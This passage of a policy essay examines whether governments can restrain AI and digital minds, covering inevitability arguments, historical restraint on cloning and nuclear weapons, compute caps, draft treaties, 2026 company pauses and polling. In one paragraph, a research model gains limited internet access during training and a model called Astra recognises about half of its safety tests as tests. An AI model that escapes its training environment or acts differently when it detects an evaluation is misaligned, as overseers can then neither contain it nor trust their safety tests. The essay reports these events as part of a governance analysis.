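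The estimates for strangers are a bigger problem. With those weights, you should let everyone abroad lose a year of life rather than give up four days of your own. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative and adds that people have other reasons not to harm strangers, because cruelty damages the cooperation they all rely on. Still, the theory is a weak basis for sharing a planet, because it gives the family dog about three-quarters of the weight of everyone abroad.

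Hendrycks also wants to use connectedness to make AI safer. An AI that had spent years with one person, and kept their shared history private, would lose part of itself if that person died. He hopes that many such AIs would defend humanity together. But connectedness would give an AI attached to a widower in Chicago hardly any reason to protect a farmer in Malawi who had never owned a computer.

### Who leaves room for a crowd?

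Metzinger and Suleyman would avoid a large population of digital minds, though both would allow any number of agents that feel nothing. Altman's merge would probably create a large population but provides no rules for it. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose could work with billions of digital minds, as long as each supported itself and people still had something to trade or own. Eigenism also allows a large population, but it would grow slowly, because Hendrycks would give newcomers little autonomy until they had built real ties with the people already here.

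A country could support a ban and still prepare for it to fail. For instance, it could pass a law now that gives all copies of a digital mind a single shared vote, which would do no harm if no digital mind ever existed. Passing that law would be much harder after the copies had registered to vote.

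## Who decides, and can the outcome still be changed?

Laws about digital minds are worth passing only if governments can still influence what companies build. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the three founders of Mechanize, argue that governments can't do this in the long run. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from reaching the bottom. On this view, the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to do it.

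### The case that there is no choice

Inventions often appear soon after they become possible, and several people may arrive at them at once. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same method of making aluminium. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

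They also argue that competition forces people to use an invention if nothing else does the job as well. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas also generate electricity, but nothing else matches a nuclear weapon, so many states built them. For a similar reason, they expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that helps workers. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without the thousand people needed to push vacuum cleaners.

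Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one person's refusal makes little difference. Hall and Héroult independently invented the same way of making aluminium, so if Hall hadn't, the world would have got it from Héroult. This is much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone refuses, because both men were trying to make aluminium. Barnett and colleagues also cite the Aztecs, who had irrigation, street grids and tax officials much like Spain's after more than 10,000 years of separate development. But Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys and didn't use them for transport.

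Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, also objects that no evidence could refute the theory. If people don't use a technology, a defender can always reply that it offered no decisive advantage or that people will adopt it later. A century without full automation would surely count against the theory, but nobody can wait that long before deciding what to do.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This is a large concession, because most people who want to restrain AI are asking for delay or regulation. A thirty-year delay could give researchers time to learn how to align superintelligence, and many people who are now sixty would die before the technology arrived.

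Believing that nothing can stop AI may also make it harder to stop. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings in which industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study attributes his view to the belief that AI is inevitable, but he may just have thought a pause lacked the votes to pass.

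### Cloned monkeys and unbuilt bombs

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. BBVA OpenMind's *The limits of cloning* reports that 19 countries signed an agreement against it on a single day in 1998, soon after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. Futurism counts 46 countries that ban all human cloning and another 32 that ban it for making babies. But Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, notes that many countries never banned it. Scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years by then, yet he knew of nobody who had tried to make a baby from one, which he calls a real mystery.

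The risks and the small reward may explain much of the restraint on human cloning. Producing two cloned monkeys took 417 eggs and 63 surrogate mothers, according to Futurism. A doctor who tried the same with people would need dozens of women to risk failed pregnancies. The baby would also have to grow up before it could give anyone an edge over a competitor, and Barnett and colleagues argue that cloning would take decades to produce any competitive advantage.

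Editing embryos' genes is a harder test of restraint, because it could give parents something they badly want. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries have laws against it. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, other scientists condemned him and a court jailed him for three years. Newer methods can change a single letter of DNA. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes a New York company that tests these methods on cells from donated embryos and wants the world to reconsider. The restraint has lasted for eight years since He broke it, but it is under more pressure now that the benefits look closer. That fits Mechanize's theory, although a rule adopted partly for safety ought to loosen if the technique becomes safe.

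Nuclear weapons fit the theory less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Maas also lists weapons that nobody built, including a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. This record is less reassuring for superintelligence, because even one builder could be too many.

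Societies can also refuse technologies worth billions, sometimes unwisely. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines nuclear power, artificially cooling the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Regulators were cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

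AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in these cases. Maas found that it helped if a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing to sell along the way. AI companies already have paying customers. AI Impacts adds that anyone can see a nuclear power station being built, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

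In one respect, AI is easier to control than cloning, which needs only a laboratory and willing volunteers. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) points out that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Barnett (not to be confused with Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI.

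### Taxes and subsidies

The mildest way to steer AI is to make helping workers more profitable than replacing them. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that workers keep their bargaining power when AI augments them and lose it when AI replaces them. He also thought augmentation could create more wealth, because it lets people do new things. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their weaving, herding and pottery, they would have had plenty of those goods but would still have lacked antibiotics.

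Brynjolfsson wanted governments to stop taxing work more heavily than capital. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took at least 25% of income from labour, but only about 5% of income from software and equipment. Suppose a worker wants to take home $60,000, and a machine that does the same job costs $70,000 before tax. At those rates the worker costs the firm $80,000 and the machine about $74,000, so the firm buys the machine even though it costs more than the worker before tax. With equal rates, the firm would keep the worker. But if the machine cost $6,000, the government would have to tax it at 900% to save the job, even with no tax on the worker.

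Tax reform would therefore mainly stop what Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call "so-so" automation, which replaces people without making production much cheaper. Spencer (2024), in *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, describes their example of self-service checkouts, which make customers do the cashier's job. Acemoglu and Johnson would also subsidise technology that helps workers, strengthen unions and break up the largest technology companies. These measures would do little to stop automation that is far cheaper than people, and they would not affect research on superintelligence and digital minds.

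Spencer, who would rather shorten the working week, thinks their arguments support him. They want ordinary people to have more say over technology, and many people might use that say to ask for a four-day week.

Drago hopes that early investment could help augmentation as it helped renewable energy, which was once far too expensive and now supplies about a third of the world's electricity. The comparison is imperfect because solar electricity is as good as electricity from coal and only had to get cheaper, whereas a worker with an AI assistant needs wages and sleep however cheap the assistant becomes. Drago says only that augmentation could keep people competitive for a long time.

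### Tools, treaties and strikes

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a firmer limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would bar companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be allowed because it does one thing very well and doesn't act on its own. Self-driving cars would be allowed too, because they can do little except drive. The rule would stop AI that could replace a whole office or run a country, but leave most medical and scientific tools alone. However, turning a chatbot into an agent may take little more than software that lets it keep acting on its own answers, and companies already sell such agents.

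He would enforce the limit partly by capping the computing power used in training at 10^27 operations. A fixed cap would soon weaken, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match a model trained at the cap after four years with about an eightieth of the computing. At the fastest rate, this would take just over a year.

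A lasting limit would therefore have to cover research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict both worldwide. The much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed within months, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The prohibition would not apply to today's chatbots or prevent any job losses they cause, and it would permit conscious machines that are not superintelligent.

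Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a compromise from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years while everyone kept using existing AI. Semafor's writer thought it read a bit like a fairy tale. But the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent when they let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

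Waiting until later to agree on a ban is risky. Peter Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a model could run on a few chips, and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, might fit on an ordinary hard drive. No country could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Most of the obstacles he considers reversible are political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a government's refusal to admit inspectors. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread.

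Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think that if automation destroyed many jobs quickly, a worldwide ban on frontier AI research could be demanded by labour movements, which have far more members than any AI safety group. Slow job losses would be less likely to prompt that demand, because people might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Disturbingly, opponents of AI might then have reason to speed up automation and oppose help for the unemployed, to make people angry enough to demand a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious and could backfire if the public found out.

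They also consider the objection that dangerous AI could arrive before the job losses, and reply that companies will have to sell useful products first because investors need profits. Evidence from late 2026 favours the objection. American unemployment is still low, while some forecasters expect an AI next year that can outdo the best human researchers. A company can use such a system in its own laboratory without putting lorry drivers out of work.

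### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted the ability to slow down and were not yet asking anyone to do so. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown.

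Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, according to a Reuters roundup in the Sowetan. Mark Zuckerberg preferred to let each company set its own pace. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed calls for a pause, while President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut off live internet access during frontier training. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI released its model Astra after outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Astra had recognised about half of the tests as tests. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases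 a high-risk system without similar protections.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the newly listed shares, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost the company much.

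The six-week training delay may not change much either. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably in large part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Better security during those weeks could still be worthwhile, because a thief who copied the model could undo any later restraint.

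Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so ChinaTalk thinks the United States could slow down by itself without necessarily losing its lead. This is a good answer to the claim that a delay of a few months would hand victory to China. It doesn't apply to a complete halt, because Chinese companies could keep advancing on their own.

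### What the public wants

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of those surveyed, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who would never accept one, so it supports a delay much better than a permanent ban.

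In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. Fewer might have supported the rules if Gallup had mentioned a more concrete drawback, such as a later cure for cancer. Rodriguez reported in 2026 that two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but people who think so could want anything from a six-week delay to a permanent ban.

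People's answers about AI and work depend heavily on whether they are asked about jobs or tasks. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 American adults about AI putting "too many people out of work permanently", and 71% were concerned, though the words "too many" make it hard to say no. Earlier that year, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers about tasks in their own jobs. Workers wanted AI to take over 46% of the tasks, even after considering the risk of losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. A bookkeeper can be glad to hand over the invoices and still dread losing the job, and most Americans say people need jobs for purpose and dignity.

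Pollsters have asked much less about AI replacing humanity. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to other minds, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI. Some supporters may have wanted to protect people's place in the world, and others to prevent machines from suffering. All these surveys polled Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

### Can a majority agree on everyone's behalf?

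Majorities often make decisions for dissenters. They can raise your taxes or build a road past your house, but they can't consent to an operation on your behalf. Being killed to make way for machines is more like the operation. John Locke, who defended majority rule, thought people couldn't give a ruler absolute power over their lives because they had no right to end those lives themselves. Many people now believe they do have that right, but they can still deny that they may give up a neighbour's life.

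Replacing people without force, through everyone choosing to stop having children, would need almost complete agreement. Even if 99.99% of people chose to have no children, the other 820,000 might go on having large families. The Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America, double in number about every 20 years. If the dissenters did the same and had enough land, there would be eight billion people again after about 270 years. The majority could make replacement permanent only by stopping the minority from having children or taking the land the minority needed.

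A vote would also exclude children. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and they would live with the results for longer than the voters would. Parents and governments make decisions for children, but they are supposed to act in the children's interests. People not yet born can't be consulted. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. By that standard, one generation could start replacing people with machines only if the next generation could stop the process.

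Refusing to build superintelligence also imposes a decision on people who disagree. A woman dying of motor neurone disease might accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure. Her grandchildren could repeal a ban, but she would already have died. If every dissenter had a veto, she could veto the ban. Her claim is a good reason to keep developing narrower medical AI during any ban. But building superintelligence would expose eight billion other people to the same risk, and no hospital would let a patient enrol her neighbours in a dangerous drug trial without their consent.
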